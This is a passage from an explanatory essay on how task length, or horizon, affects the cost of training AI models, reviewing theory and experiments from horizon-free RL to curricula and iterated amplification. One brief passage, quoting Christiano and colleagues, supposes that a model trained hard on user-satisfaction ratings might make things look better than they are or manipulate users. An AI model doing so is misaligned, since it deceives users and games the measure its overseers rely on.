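Li and colleagues went further in 2021 and found a method whose number of episodes doesn't depend on H at all, although it grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, reduced the number to about S⁹A³/ε². Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reduced it again to about SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε. (These expressions leave out constants and some logarithms.) The term SA/ε² is also the minimum for problems with one decision per episode. When ε is small enough for that term to dominate, a million-step task needs about as many episodes as a one-step task.

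The value of being in a state depends on how much time is left, so a million-step task has a million lists of values, and the learner's estimates must be accurate for all of them. But extra time never makes a state less valuable, and no value can exceed 1. If the values are rounded down to the nearest hundredth, each state's value can change at most a hundred times as the time left increases. With ten states, there are at most 1,001 different lists, however long the task. Zhou and colleagues use a more careful form of this rounding in their proof.

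The practical gain is smaller than the formulas suggest, because the logarithm already added little for tasks of any realistic length. For the robot with ten rooms and four directions, and an error of 0.1, SA/ε² is 4,000 episodes but S⁸A³/ε is 64 billion. The second term remains larger unless the error is below about one part in 160 million. An older method in the paper's comparison of results still depends on log H, but its formula gives only about 110,000 episodes for a million-step task. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real robot might learn far faster under any of the methods.

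### What the theorems assume

The results require the rules of the environment to stay the same throughout the episode. If the rules change from step to step, the learner has to learn a separate set for each of the H steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that the regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy, must then include an extra factor of √H. It grows roughly as √(SAHK), so the average loss per episode is about √(SAH/K). Reducing this loss to ε takes about SAH/ε² episodes, which is proportional to H. Each episode has H steps, so the total number of steps grows with H².

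Real jobs lie between these cases. A bricklayer building a longer wall repeats the same skill, while someone building a whole house has to lay foundations, install wiring and put on a roof. Each attempt at a longer task is longer, and the number of attempts needed may also rise if each stage brings new things to learn. That number doesn't have to rise if the task reuses a fixed set of skills.

The number of states can also grow with the task. In text generation, if the state is all the text so far, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than 100 trillion possible states after three tokens. That is too many to store in a table, and it makes a formula containing S⁸ useless. Researchers have extended the results to settings where the learner can generalise from one state to another. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves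 a horizon-free bound for environments with too many states to list, provided that a limited number of known features describe them in a suitable way.

*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple and common method. The learner chooses, from a set of candidate models of the environment, the one that makes its observations most probable, then uses that model to plan. When it is unsure how the environment works, it assumes the most favourable possibility, which leads it to try things it knows little about. The number of episodes it needs depends on how many candidate models there are and how long the environment can keep producing results the learner didn't expect, but it grows at most logarithmically with H. Wang and colleagues conclude that long-horizon planning is not the reason reinforcement learning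 needs a lot of data.

Their bound also shrinks when the total reward varies less from one episode to the next, and it is much smaller in an environment with no randomness. This fits the earlier calculation, in which noise from later steps increased the number of attempts needed. Much software is nearly deterministic, because the same command in the same situation usually gives the same result.

These theorems don't conflict with Ord's argument. Their learners observe where every action leads, and most of the results assume that the learners know the reward rule in advance, so they can learn a great deal from an episode that earns no reward. A language model that trains only on a final pass or fail makes much less use of what it sees. The theorems show that long tasks needn't require many more attempts, but they don't show that developers' training methods achieve this. Their bounds also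 count experience rather than FLOP, so they leave out the computation used for planning between episodes, which can be substantial when the environment is complicated.

### Copying an expert over many steps

A learner can avoid searching for rewards if it has an expert to copy. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the trainer records an expert's actions and trains a model to predict them. Pretraining is a special case in which the experts are human writers and the actions are tokens.

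The traditional worry is that errors compound. Suppose the model makes a mistake at one step in 10,000. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, and it may get every remaining step wrong. If it does, a mistake at the start of an H-step task spoils about H steps and a mistake near the end spoils only a few, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about H²/20,000. That is half a step in a 100-step task and 50 steps in a 1,000-step task, a hundredfold increase for a task ten times as long. If the expert shows the model how to recover, the number of spoiled steps can grow in proportion to H rather than H², but the expert then has to take part in training.

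*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this account is too pessimistic. The paper studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. Developers also use this loss in pretraining. If the total reward is bounded and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given result need not depend on H. If each step earns its own reward, so that the total can grow with length, the number grows linearly with H in the simpler cases the paper studied.

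The older calculation keeps the mistake rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations contain more examples. With n demonstrations of H steps each, the model has nH examples of the same rule, and its mistake rate per step can fall roughly in proportion to 1/(nH). The chance of any mistake over H steps is then about 1/n, whatever the length. The trainer still has to process nH steps, so total computation is proportional to length, as it was for the learners in the theorems about rewards.

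*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantee in a form that allows a numerical example. For a small model with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each, on a task scored from 0 to 1, about 2.2 million demonstrations are enough to bring the model's average score within 0.1 of the expert's, with 99% confidence. The number is the same whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. This is a worst-case figure, and a real model might need far fewer demonstrations.

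This guarantee requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduce the expert exactly, which is rarely true in practice. A small model may be unable to match a large one it is copying, and a self-driving car may lack a camera where the human driver looked. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can compound in such cases. They measure error by how far the model's distribution of whole sequences is from the expert's. Sometimes the best available model has a small error that doesn't grow with length, but next-token prediction produces another model whose error is larger by a factor proportional to H. A modified version of next-token prediction limits the factor to roughly H in general, but no method that adds up a separate penalty for each token can do substantially better.

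The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the problem. A known statistical method keeps the factor constant at any length, but it takes too much computation to be practical. A proof for one simplified family of language models shows that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can remove most of the dependence on length. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, a developer can reduce the factor from H to a fixed fraction of H, but the computation required rises steeply as the fraction gets smaller.

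A mismatch between the model and the expert that is harmless over a hundred steps can be serious over ten thousand, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't fix it. A larger model might, because it can match the expert more closely. Where the error is proportional to length, halving the best available model's mismatch with the expert would let the developer double the sequence's length without making the result worse. The extra cost of a longer task would then come from training a larger model, even if the number of demonstrations stayed the same.

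## What happens to training cost when only the length of the task changes?

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length. A month-long research project requires skills that an hour's bug fix doesn't, so if the project takes more training, the extra length may not be the reason. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to vary it while holding the rest of the task fixed. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) ran the first direct test of this kind on Cotra's assumption that the experience a model needs grows in proportion to the horizon.

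### Labelling digits with an adjustable horizon

The three OpenAI researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At every step the model classifies a random digit and immediately earns one point if it is right and nothing if wrong. The stream of digits has no end, and the model's answers don't affect which digit comes next.

A sensible trainer would judge each answer only by its own point. Hilton and colleagues instead had the training program credit each answer with later points too, giving them less weight the later they came. They chose a horizon h and set the discount factor to

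γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

With h at 1, γ is 0 and each answer gets credit only for its own point. With h at 3, γ is a half, so an answer gets full credit for its own point, half for the next and a quarter for the one after. With h at 256, the longest horizon tested, a point earned 256 steps later counts for about 14% of its value.

Each digit is drawn independently at random, so the later points carry no information about the earlier answer and only add noise. Raising h therefore makes credit assignment harder without changing the task or the skill it requires.

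The amount of noise is easy to work out. The variances of independent points add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight, so the later points contribute

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = (h + 1/h − 2)/4

times the variance of a single point. This is zero when h is 1, a third when h is 3 and 63.5 when h is 256. For long horizons it is close to h/4. The same expression appears in the paper's main theoretical result, which concerns the gradient, the adjustment to the parameters that the training program calculates from a batch of experience. For a simple training method, the gradient's variance is approximately

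Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that would remain if each answer got credit only for its own point, and Π sets how much noise the later points add. Neither depends on h. A trainer can offset a doubled variance by averaging over twice as many digits, so the number of digits needed should be a constant plus a term proportional to h.

Hilton and colleagues checked this by training image-recognition networks, the largest with 512 times as many parameters as the smallest, and counting the digit images each needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts followed the predicted pattern closely, though less well for short horizons and for the larger networks. At very short horizons, the number of images needed fell as the horizon grew, which they suspect came from poorly tuned settings.

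### What the constant does to Cotra's formula

Suppose a model needs a million digits plus another 100,000 for each unit of horizon. Raising the horizon from 1 to 10 increases the total from 1.1 million to 2 million, which is less than double. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 increases the total from 11 million to 101 million, or about ninefold. Cotra's formula has no constant, so it gives a tenfold increase in both cases. The experiment suggests that her formula is nearly right once the horizon is long enough, but overestimates the increase at shorter horizons. Hilton and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the constant ever becomes negligible for realistic tasks.

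In the previous section's calculation about choosing between two openings, making the task ten times longer raised the training cost a hundredfold. In the digit experiment, it raises the cost at most tenfold, because every digit is another chance to practise the same decision. An attempt at the earlier task gave only one chance to practise choosing an opening, however long the attempt was.

Cotra also assumed that the horizon multiplies the cost by the same factor for models of every size. To test this, Hilton and colleagues studied how to divide a larger budget between a bigger model and more experience. They found that the best model size grows as a power of the training computation. If the exponent is 0.5, a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the computation. (Cotra's α of 0.8 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.56.) In their theory, once the horizon h is large, doubling it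 doubles the computation for every size of model and does not change the exponent.

The measured lines moved sideways but also became somewhat shallower. The researchers attributed the shallower slope to training that was too short for the larger networks to reach their most efficient point at long horizons. The claim that the exponent stays the same therefore depends more on the theory than on the measurements.

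They also trained models on several simple video games and on a one-on-one version of Dota 2. The exponents ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, a range that includes the values other researchers had measured for language models. The amount of training differed far more, with a network of a given size needing about 2,000 times as much on Dota 2 as on digits with a horizon of 1. A longer horizon may explain part of this gap, but Dota 2 differs from digit labelling in almost every other way.

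Hilton and colleagues speculate that the delay between the actions the model is currently learning and their reward is what matters in a real task. This delay may grow during training, as the model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. The discount factor would then set only an upper limit on the horizon. If so, using a single value of H for a whole job, as in Cotra's formula, would overstate the cost of early training.

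The paper also covers the computation needed to run the environment, which Cotra left out. If a simulator takes as much computation per step as a model with a million parameters, it doubles the total for a model of that size but adds only 1% for a model with a hundred million. Cotra's omission therefore makes little difference if the model takes much more computation to run than its environment.

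The result therefore implies a lower training cost at a given horizon than strict proportionality would. But the experiment did not include tasks where a model rarely earns any reward. An untrained network guessing among ten digits is right a tenth of the time, so it gets useful feedback from the start. If rewards were scarce as well as the horizon long, the cost could rise again.

### Could anyone measure the horizon of a real job?

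Later in 2023, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch researcher, reviewed other people's measurements for evidence on the same rule. It reports, as Shah had, that theory favours an α of 1, though only weakly. The most careful large-scale measurement for language, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, also gave 1. Other published values differ widely, and a reader who commented on the review put the range at roughly 0.3 to 1.6.

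This range matters because forecasters extrapolate a long way. A model 3,000 times larger than those researchers have measured needs about 11 times as much experience if α is 0.3, and about 370,000 times as much if α is 1.6. The reviewer thought the true uncertainty was narrower, and that α was more likely than not to be 1. Many of the other measurements are probably wrong, since some of the best-equipped teams made mistakes in the experiments.

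The reviewer doubted that forecasters could use the rule, partly because developers can save computation by doing most of the training on short tasks, and partly because the horizon is so hard to measure. Even if α is exactly 1, a forecaster has to know how much the horizon multiplies the computation needed. One way to find out is to train models of many sizes on the task and fit a curve. Few organisations could do this carefully enough, and the answer would hold only for existing training methods. The alternative is to reason from the length of the task's feedback loops, which probably gives too high a figure. Someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback long before the annual accounts, from a customer's reply or a meeting that goes badly. But nobody knows how to divide the job into these shorter loops or how much weight to give each one.

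The reviewer therefore saw little benefit in refining Cotra's three bands, and suggested putting more weight on the shorter ones. Developers had already turned several long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones. Pretraining and expert iteration are examples. In expert iteration, a model searches for good solutions and then trains to imitate the best of them.

Hilton and colleagues had trouble measuring their constants even though they had set the horizon themselves. Their fitted exponents depended on which part of the training run they used, and they warned against relying on the exact values. A forecaster estimating the horizon of scientific research would have far less information.

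### Longer puzzles with the reward at the end

Sunghwan Kim and eight co-authors tested how task length affects the training of language models in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They built sets of tasks that follow the same rules and need the same kind of reasoning but take different numbers of actions to complete. In Sudoku, they set the length by the number of empty cells. They also used Rush Hour and a web-navigation task, and ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

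Greater length alone made training unstable. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a machine-written summary of the study, models improved steadily on shorter puzzles, but on longer ones their performance could suddenly collapse. The researchers blame the two difficulties described in the previous section: successes are rare, and it is hard to tell which actions caused a failure.

They found two changes that made training more stable and raised success rates. One was to let the model bundle several actions into a single turn, such as filling three cells at once. The puzzle stays as hard as before, since the model must still place every digit correctly, but the training program has fewer separate decisions to spread the final score across. WisPaper reports that bundling worked better when the model could choose the size of each bundle.

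The other change was to reward subgoals, such as completing one of the nine three-by-three boxes. Suppose a puzzle has 45 empty cells, five in each box, and the model fills each cell correctly 90% of the time. It completes the whole puzzle in fewer than 1% of attempts, but completes any given box in 59% of them. If each completed box earns a reward, almost every attempt includes some success that training can reinforce.

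These results don't provide a price per step that can be compared with Cotra's. When training collapses, the developer has paid for the computation but has no working model, and more of the same training may not help. Most of the evidence also comes from one small model, so a larger model, or one with better-tuned training, might handle longer puzzles before training became unstable.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, which studies offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns only from recorded attempts. Standard methods failed on complex long tasks even with a billion recorded steps, and shortening the effective horizon helped. Because the model doesn't practise, a shortage of successes during practice can't explain the failures. But the tasks were complex as well as long, so the failures are weaker evidence about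 length alone.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results are compatible

Hilton and colleagues found that cost rose steadily, whereas Kim's team found that training could fail altogether. The results differ mainly because the model gets feedback at different times. In the digit task, it earns or misses a point at every step. In the puzzles, most of the feedback comes at the end, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

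Suppose a trainer cut the stream of digits into blocks and gave a point only when the model labelled a whole block correctly. An untrained model would earn a point about once in 100,000 blocks of five digits, and once in a million billion blocks of 15. The digits would be no harder to recognise, but the model would almost never receive a reward to learn from. In the original experiment, an untrained model earns a point every ten digits on average, whatever the horizon.

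As in the previous section's 50-step example, rewards are no longer scarce once the model is good. At 99% accuracy per digit, where Hilton and colleagues stopped counting, the model would get 86% of the 15-digit blocks right. A developer who starts with a capable pretrained model may therefore see costs rise roughly in line with length, while another who trains a weaker model on the same task makes no progress. For a simplified model of such tasks, *h1* (2025) proves that the number of attempts needed to learn from end rewards alone grows exponentially with length.

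The two studies also changed different things. With a horizon of 256 in the digit task, the training program spreads credit over many steps, even though the task needs only one. A Sudoku with 45 empty cells requires at least 45 correct entries. The 2023 digit experiment therefore isolates the noise caused by poor credit assignment, while the 2026 Sudoku experiment adds the problem of making many correct moves in a row.

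Some of that noise depends on the training method. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared standard reinforcement learning with evolution strategies on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells, giving a reward only for a complete solution. They argue that in standard reinforcement learning the noise in the gradient grows almost linearly with the number of actions, because the training program adds up an adjustment for every action and multiplies the sum by one final score. Evolution strategies make small random changes to all of a model's parameters, run each altered copy through the whole task, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Each final score is therefore used to evaluate only one set of parameter changes, however many actions the attempt contains.

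This is close to the comparison in Cotra's definition of the effective horizon, which concerns how long it takes to tell whether a small change to a model helped. Each altered copy of the model still has to complete the task, so each attempt takes more compute as the task gets longer. But the extra actions don't necessarily increase the number of attempts needed.

With equal computation, the two approaches did about equally well on puzzles with 5 and 10 empty cells. On puzzles with 15, evolution strategies scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the best reinforcement learning result. Zheng and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction, but the test had only 32 puzzles at each length, so the lead amounts to four puzzles. Their method doesn't solve the problem of rare success either, and they report that the differences in score between altered copies shrank as the puzzles got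 longer.

### Does practice on short versions carry over?

The ICML study's most useful result for a developer is that training on shorter puzzles carried over to longer ones. WisPaper gives the example of a model that was trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could still solve some with 45. If this held generally, a developer could pay for training on short tasks and get a model that does long ones.

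Accuracy at each step probably explains this. A model that fills each cell correctly 99% of the time solves 74% of puzzles with 30 empty cells and 64% of those with 45. At 95% accuracy per cell, it solves 21% and 10%. If stable training on shorter puzzles produces a more accurate model, it can therefore work better than unstable training on puzzles of the length the developer cares about. However, models did less well when a puzzle required a solving technique that hadn't appeared in training.

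Other experiments found much less carry-over to longer tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained the same Qwen3-1.7B on examples of correct actions in four-step workflows. The model then completed every four-step workflow, but only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with 16 steps.

To see why, they gave the model a correct history up to each point and checked its next action. After the fourth step, its accuracy fell to 68.8% in the eight-step workflows and 50.4% in the 16-step ones. At 68.8% accuracy per step, the model would complete all four remaining steps about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. At 50.4%, it would almost never complete the remaining 12. The model was failing at the later steps even when the history contained no errors.

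Later steps in these workflows differ somewhat from early ones because the model has to keep track of more accumulated results. The researchers point out that their test can't separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the accumulated material. In Sudoku, by contrast, the current board contains all the information needed for the next move, and the puzzle gets easier as it fills up. The model could learn the longer workflows when trained on them directly, so it wasn't simply too small for the task.

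*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when models planned the shortest route across a map. The models transferred well to maps they hadn't seen, but consistently failed when the routes were longer than those in training. The longer routes followed the same rules, so shared rules aren't enough for training on short tasks to carry over to longer ones. The model also has to apply those rules reliably in situations that come up only later in a long attempt.

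### How long should the trainer let an attempt run?

A developer also has to set a limit on how long an unsuccessful attempt can run. If the limit is too low, the model can't finish the harder tasks. If it is too high, the developer pays for many unproductive steps. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, measured this trade-off on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and on a test of how well models call software tools. In both, the model gets only a pass or fail at the end. Success rates rose with the limit up to a point and then levelled off, while the cost of training kept rising in proportion to the length of the attempts.

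Their method adjusts the limit during training. The program records how many steps recent successful attempts took, finds the number of steps within which 90% of them finished, and adds a few more so that the model can try something harder. It then moves the limit part of the way towards this target. For example, if the limit is 50 and 90% of successes take 20 steps or fewer, adding five gives a target of 25. Moving a tenth of the way there lowers the limit to 47.5. If successful attempts later get longer, the limit rises again.

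The limit settled in the range where success had levelled off, whether it started at 10 or 50. On models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the method reached higher success rates than the alternatives, and on AppWorld it used up to 25% fewer tokens per round of training. That saving is worthwhile for a developer but far smaller than the thousandfold difference between Cotra's neighbouring bands.

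The rule also adjusts the limit using only attempts that succeed within the current limit. If a set of tasks contains many that take 15 steps and a few that take 200, the successes will come from the short ones, and the limit may settle far below what the long ones require. The rule can keep a developer from overpaying for tasks the model can already do sometimes, but it doesn't show how much it would cost to teach the model tasks it can't yet do.

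Training on longer examples can even make a model worse at short tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models that learned to use a computer's command line from recordings of different lengths. Those trained on the longest recordings were best at recovering from problems, but on simple tasks they tended to keep going after they had a working answer, and sometimes broke it. On one text-editing task, a model trained on recordings of up to half the maximum length succeeded in five of eight tries and averaged 13 rounds of interaction, while the model trained on the longest recordings succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23 rounds.

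## How can a model learn a long task from short ones?

Suppose an engineering firm has a hundred-page bridge design and wants to know the largest risks in building it. It could write a program that gives each chapter to a separate copy of an existing model, has each copy list the risks it finds, and has one more copy merge the lists. This method, decomposition in use, needs no new training, but the firm pays to run all the copies every time, and they may all miss a risk that arises only from two chapters together.

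A developer can also split the job during training, so that the model practises on short pieces. Once it has learned enough, it may read the whole design and answer in one go. Only splitting the job during training can reduce the cost of training the model. Karnofsky's essay writer splits the job during both training and use, since it practises writing single sentences and then writes the essay one sentence at a time.

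Cotra, whose formula suggested that long tasks would be expensive to train, also listed ways to avoid long attempts. A trainer might reward actions that people expect to turn out well, or build long chains of reasoning out of short steps. Skills learned on short tasks might extend to longer ones without further training. Or the long-range part of a job might be so simple that the model needs few examples to learn it.

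### Early approval in place of late results

Cotra compares a model to a small child to explain how it could learn long-range behaviour from quick feedback. Small children brush their teeth and do their homework mainly to please adults, though the benefits come years later. The adults already know which habits help in the long run, so the child doesn't have to find out by experience. Similarly, people could score a model's actions by how well they expect those actions to turn out, or the model could copy experts whose actions already take the future into account.

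This saves the most when actions are easier to judge than to produce. Suppose people rate 10,000 actions, and the trainer uses the ratings to teach a small model to predict which actions those people would approve of. The small model can then score a hundred million actions by a much larger model, without anyone waiting to see how those actions turn out.

The method depends on people knowing what will work. Teachers know that homework helps, but scientists often disagree about which experiment to run next. A model trained on their approval learns their opinions, including the mistaken ones. Heavy training on a stand-in score can also make the real results worse. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of users' reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes with long-term benefit. A system trained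 hard enough to raise it might make things look better than they are or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### Building long reasoning out of short steps

People can often explain a long-range decision as a series of small judgements. In Cotra's example, an owner sells her company because she thinks the offer is good. She thinks so because the company would need many more users to be worth that much, and she has no idea how to find them. A model that had learned to make such judgements one at a time could combine them to reach a decision, though slowly and with extra computation. It could then be trained to reach the same decision directly.

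Christiano and colleagues had already turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification, which they tried on five artificial tasks. In one of them, a table pairs each number from 1 to 64 with another number in the same range, never using one twice. The question is where you end up if you start at, say, 5 and look up the next number 64 times. An expert can split this into two questions about 32 steps each. One cycle of training then works as follows:

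1. The expert asks the current model where 32 steps from 5 lead, and the model answers 19. The expert asks where 32 steps from 19 lead, and the model answers 40. The expert gives 40 as the final answer, and the program records the whole exchange.
2. A second model trains on these records to predict what the expert would ask and how the expert would combine the answers.
3. This stand-in takes over the expert's part and, with the current model's help, answers many more questions in the same way.
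4. The current model trains to give these final answers by itself, without asking anything in between.

The improved model then answers the smaller questions in the next cycle, though in practice all four parts run at once. At first the model answers at random, so the expert gets good results only on questions that need no help, such as those that take a single look at the table. The model learns to copy those answers. The expert can then combine two one-step answers into a two-step answer, and the model learns to give two-step answers directly. After six doublings, the model can do 64 steps without anyone having had to work through all 64.

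Expert iteration is nearly the same, except that a search program replaces the expert. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search program uses these suggestions to look many moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network then trains to suggest the better move immediately, so the next search starts from a stronger network.

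AlphaZero also learns from who won each game. Amplification has no outside result to correct it, because Christiano and colleagues designed it for questions whose answers nobody can check, so small errors can build up. Suppose the model gets 0.1% of one-step questions wrong, and each doubling in the number of steps adds another 0.1%. Each longer answer also relies on two answers with half as many steps, and is wrong if either of them is. By 64 steps, about 12% of the answers are wrong.

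In the experiments, amplification learned all five tasks, needing at worst modestly more training than a model trained on correct answers. It also took about twice as much computation per question, because the program had to work out the answers it trained on. But it needed far less expert labour, using tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question where ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. This would help greatly with tasks where a correct answer takes months to obtain. The experiments give no evidence, however, that learning from short pieces takes less computation.

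The experiments also used a hand-written program instead of a human expert to split the questions, so the results don't show whether people can split real work this way. Both methods had to start on small versions of each task, because otherwise even a model given the correct answers couldn't learn in a reasonable time.

### When short skills extend by themselves

A model that has learned to carry can add numbers of any length, while one that has only memorised the answers to all two-digit additions will fail at three digits. Cotra expects a large enough model, trained on sums of increasing size, to eventually learn the general rule, because that is the most natural way to do well at all of them. The trainer can encourage this by using numbers large enough to make memorisation impractical. There are about 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but 100 million trillion below ten billion.

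She thinks we should expect some carry-over of this kind, because evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, yet people make plans that take much longer than a generation. In the experiments in the previous section, however, carry-over varied a great deal. Practice on short Sudoku puzzles helped with long ones in the 2026 ICML study, but models that had learned to plan short routes failed consistently on longer ones. A developer who relies on carry-over therefore has to test for it on long tasks. This costs much less than training on them, but somebody still has to build the tasks and grade the results.

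### How many long examples does a model need?

In another of Cotra's illustrations, a model controls a body with many complicated moving parts. If it moves left for 10,000 steps it earns a point, and nothing else earns anything. Learning to move is very hard, but it is a short-range skill. Each test of which way to go takes 10,000 steps, but "keep going left" is a simple thing to learn. If the model needs N examples that last one step and M examples that last 10,000, the effective horizon of the whole problem is something like the average:

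(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With N = 1,000 and M = 1, the average is 11,000/1,001, or about 11. Training takes 11,000 steps, 10,000 of them on the single long example, compared with ten million if all the examples had to be long. But the average rises quickly with M, to 100 with ten long examples and 910 with a hundred.

The formula also assumes that the model learns something from each long example. A model that moved at random would almost never earn the point, so one attempt wouldn't be enough for it to learn from.

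OpenAI's Dota 2 program may be a real example of this. Cotra puts a typical game at about 20 minutes, but the program became strong with a horizon of only about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could beat human players even though its overall strategy was mediocre. She finds it plausible that strategy used a smaller part of the network and so needed fewer long examples, though nobody knows how to measure how much of a network each skill uses. The example is less encouraging for work that depends mainly on strategy, such as research, where running tests very quickly can't fully make up for choosing the wrong question.

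For a model that does the hardest human work, the size of M is largely a guess. If only 1% of its examples had to last a year, the average would still be more than three and a half days. Cotra was inclined to expect something like this when she began her research, but ended up very uncertain. One clue in the other direction is that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which suggests that evolution had relatively little to learn over such long periods. When she used the genome's size to set the number of parameters, with horizons of a year or more, her median estimate of training compute fell to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, some 30,000 times less than in her long band. She was sceptical of this estimate, partly because similar reasoning implied that somebody should already have used a small amount of compute to train a model that learns new games quickly.

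Cotra expected developers to combine these methods. They might start with jobs that come in episodes of a few hours or days, such as deciding whether to invest in a new company, and have people do whatever the model still couldn't. She thought such methods could bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes, but that this was more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, because developers would first have to build the tools and learn how to use them.

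### Chains of school maths problems

A curriculum is a training order that starts with short or easy tasks and lengthens them as the model improves. *h1* tests one on maths problems from GSM8K, a public collection of word problems at the level of 11- and 12-year-olds. The researchers linked the problems by using the answer to each one as a number in the next. In one chain, the first answer is the $10 a babysitter earned. In the second problem, a girl wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and the answer is the $5 she still needs. In the third, a man writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The training program checks only this final answer, which is 1,040.

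The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each stage. For comparison, they trained other copies in simpler ways with the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of new chains that each copy solved.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on a random mixture | Trained only on chains of five | Curriculum |
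|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

Practising only chains of five problems didn't help the model solve them, because it solved so few at the start that it rarely earned a reward. Practising only single problems didn't help much with chains either. The curriculum worked because each stage gave the model more successes to learn from in the next. After practising chains of up to four, it solved 9.2% of chains of five without having seen any in training.

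These gains are large compared with where the model started, but it still failed nine out of ten chains of five. The copy trained on the random mixture also did oddly badly. Its training included many single problems it could already solve, yet it ended up much worse at chains than a copy with no training. Something may have gone wrong in its training, and a better-tuned comparison might reduce the curriculum's advantage.

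Some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks. Its average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single GSM8K problems. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, though it became slightly worse at geometry. With 128 tries at each chain of six, seven or eight problems, the curriculum-trained model still did better than the original, so it had apparently gained some ability to solve chains that the original could not.

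In another experiment, the researchers kept the total number of practice problems fixed but included more short chains and fewer long ones, and trained at each stage until the model stopped improving. A mild shift towards short chains gave equally good results but took more computation. A developer may still prefer this, since long examples can be expensive to produce, but the extra computation could cancel out the savings.

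### From exponential to polynomial cost

*h1* also proves that with a curriculum, the number of attempts needed does not grow exponentially with the task's length, as it does when the model practises only the full task. If the model at first gets each step right half the time, and any mistake ruins the result, about one attempt in a million succeeds at a 20-step task and one in a trillion at a 40-step task.

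With a curriculum, the model practises the first step until it almost always gets it right, then the first two together, and so on. To have a 50% chance of completing all 20 steps, it has to get each step right about 96.6% of the time before moving on. At the start of each stage, it then reaches the new step in at least half its attempts and gets it right in half of those, so at least one attempt in four earns a reward, however long the full task is.

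The number of attempts per update still has to grow in proportion to the length of the full task. The model must make fewer mistakes per step on a longer task, and it needs more attempts to learn from mistakes when they are rare. Longer tasks also have more stages, and the attempts in the later stages are longer. If each stage takes the same number of updates, the total number of practice steps grows roughly as the cube of the length. Going from 20 steps to 40 then multiplies the total by about eight, rather than by two million. This is still faster than the proportional growth in Cotra's formula.

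The proof assumes that every added step requires a new skill that the model can't learn from shorter chains. This is pessimistic, since practice on chains of four clearly helped with chains of five in the experiment. If practice carries over, later stages should be quicker. The proof also makes more optimistic assumptions, namely that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier, has a moderate chance of getting each new step right at the start, and doesn't learn too slowly as it approaches mastery.

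The trainer also needs to be able to grade the first few steps separately from the rest of the task. This is easy for linked maths problems, because each one has its own answer. To teach a model to run a research project, a developer would have to decide what counts as doing the first week correctly, and a project with a sensible first week may still fail to produce a result.

### How far does accuracy at each step go?

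If a model gets every step right with probability p, and no step affects another, it gets H steps in a row right with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to the success rate s that we want, and solving for H, gives the length of task it can do:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

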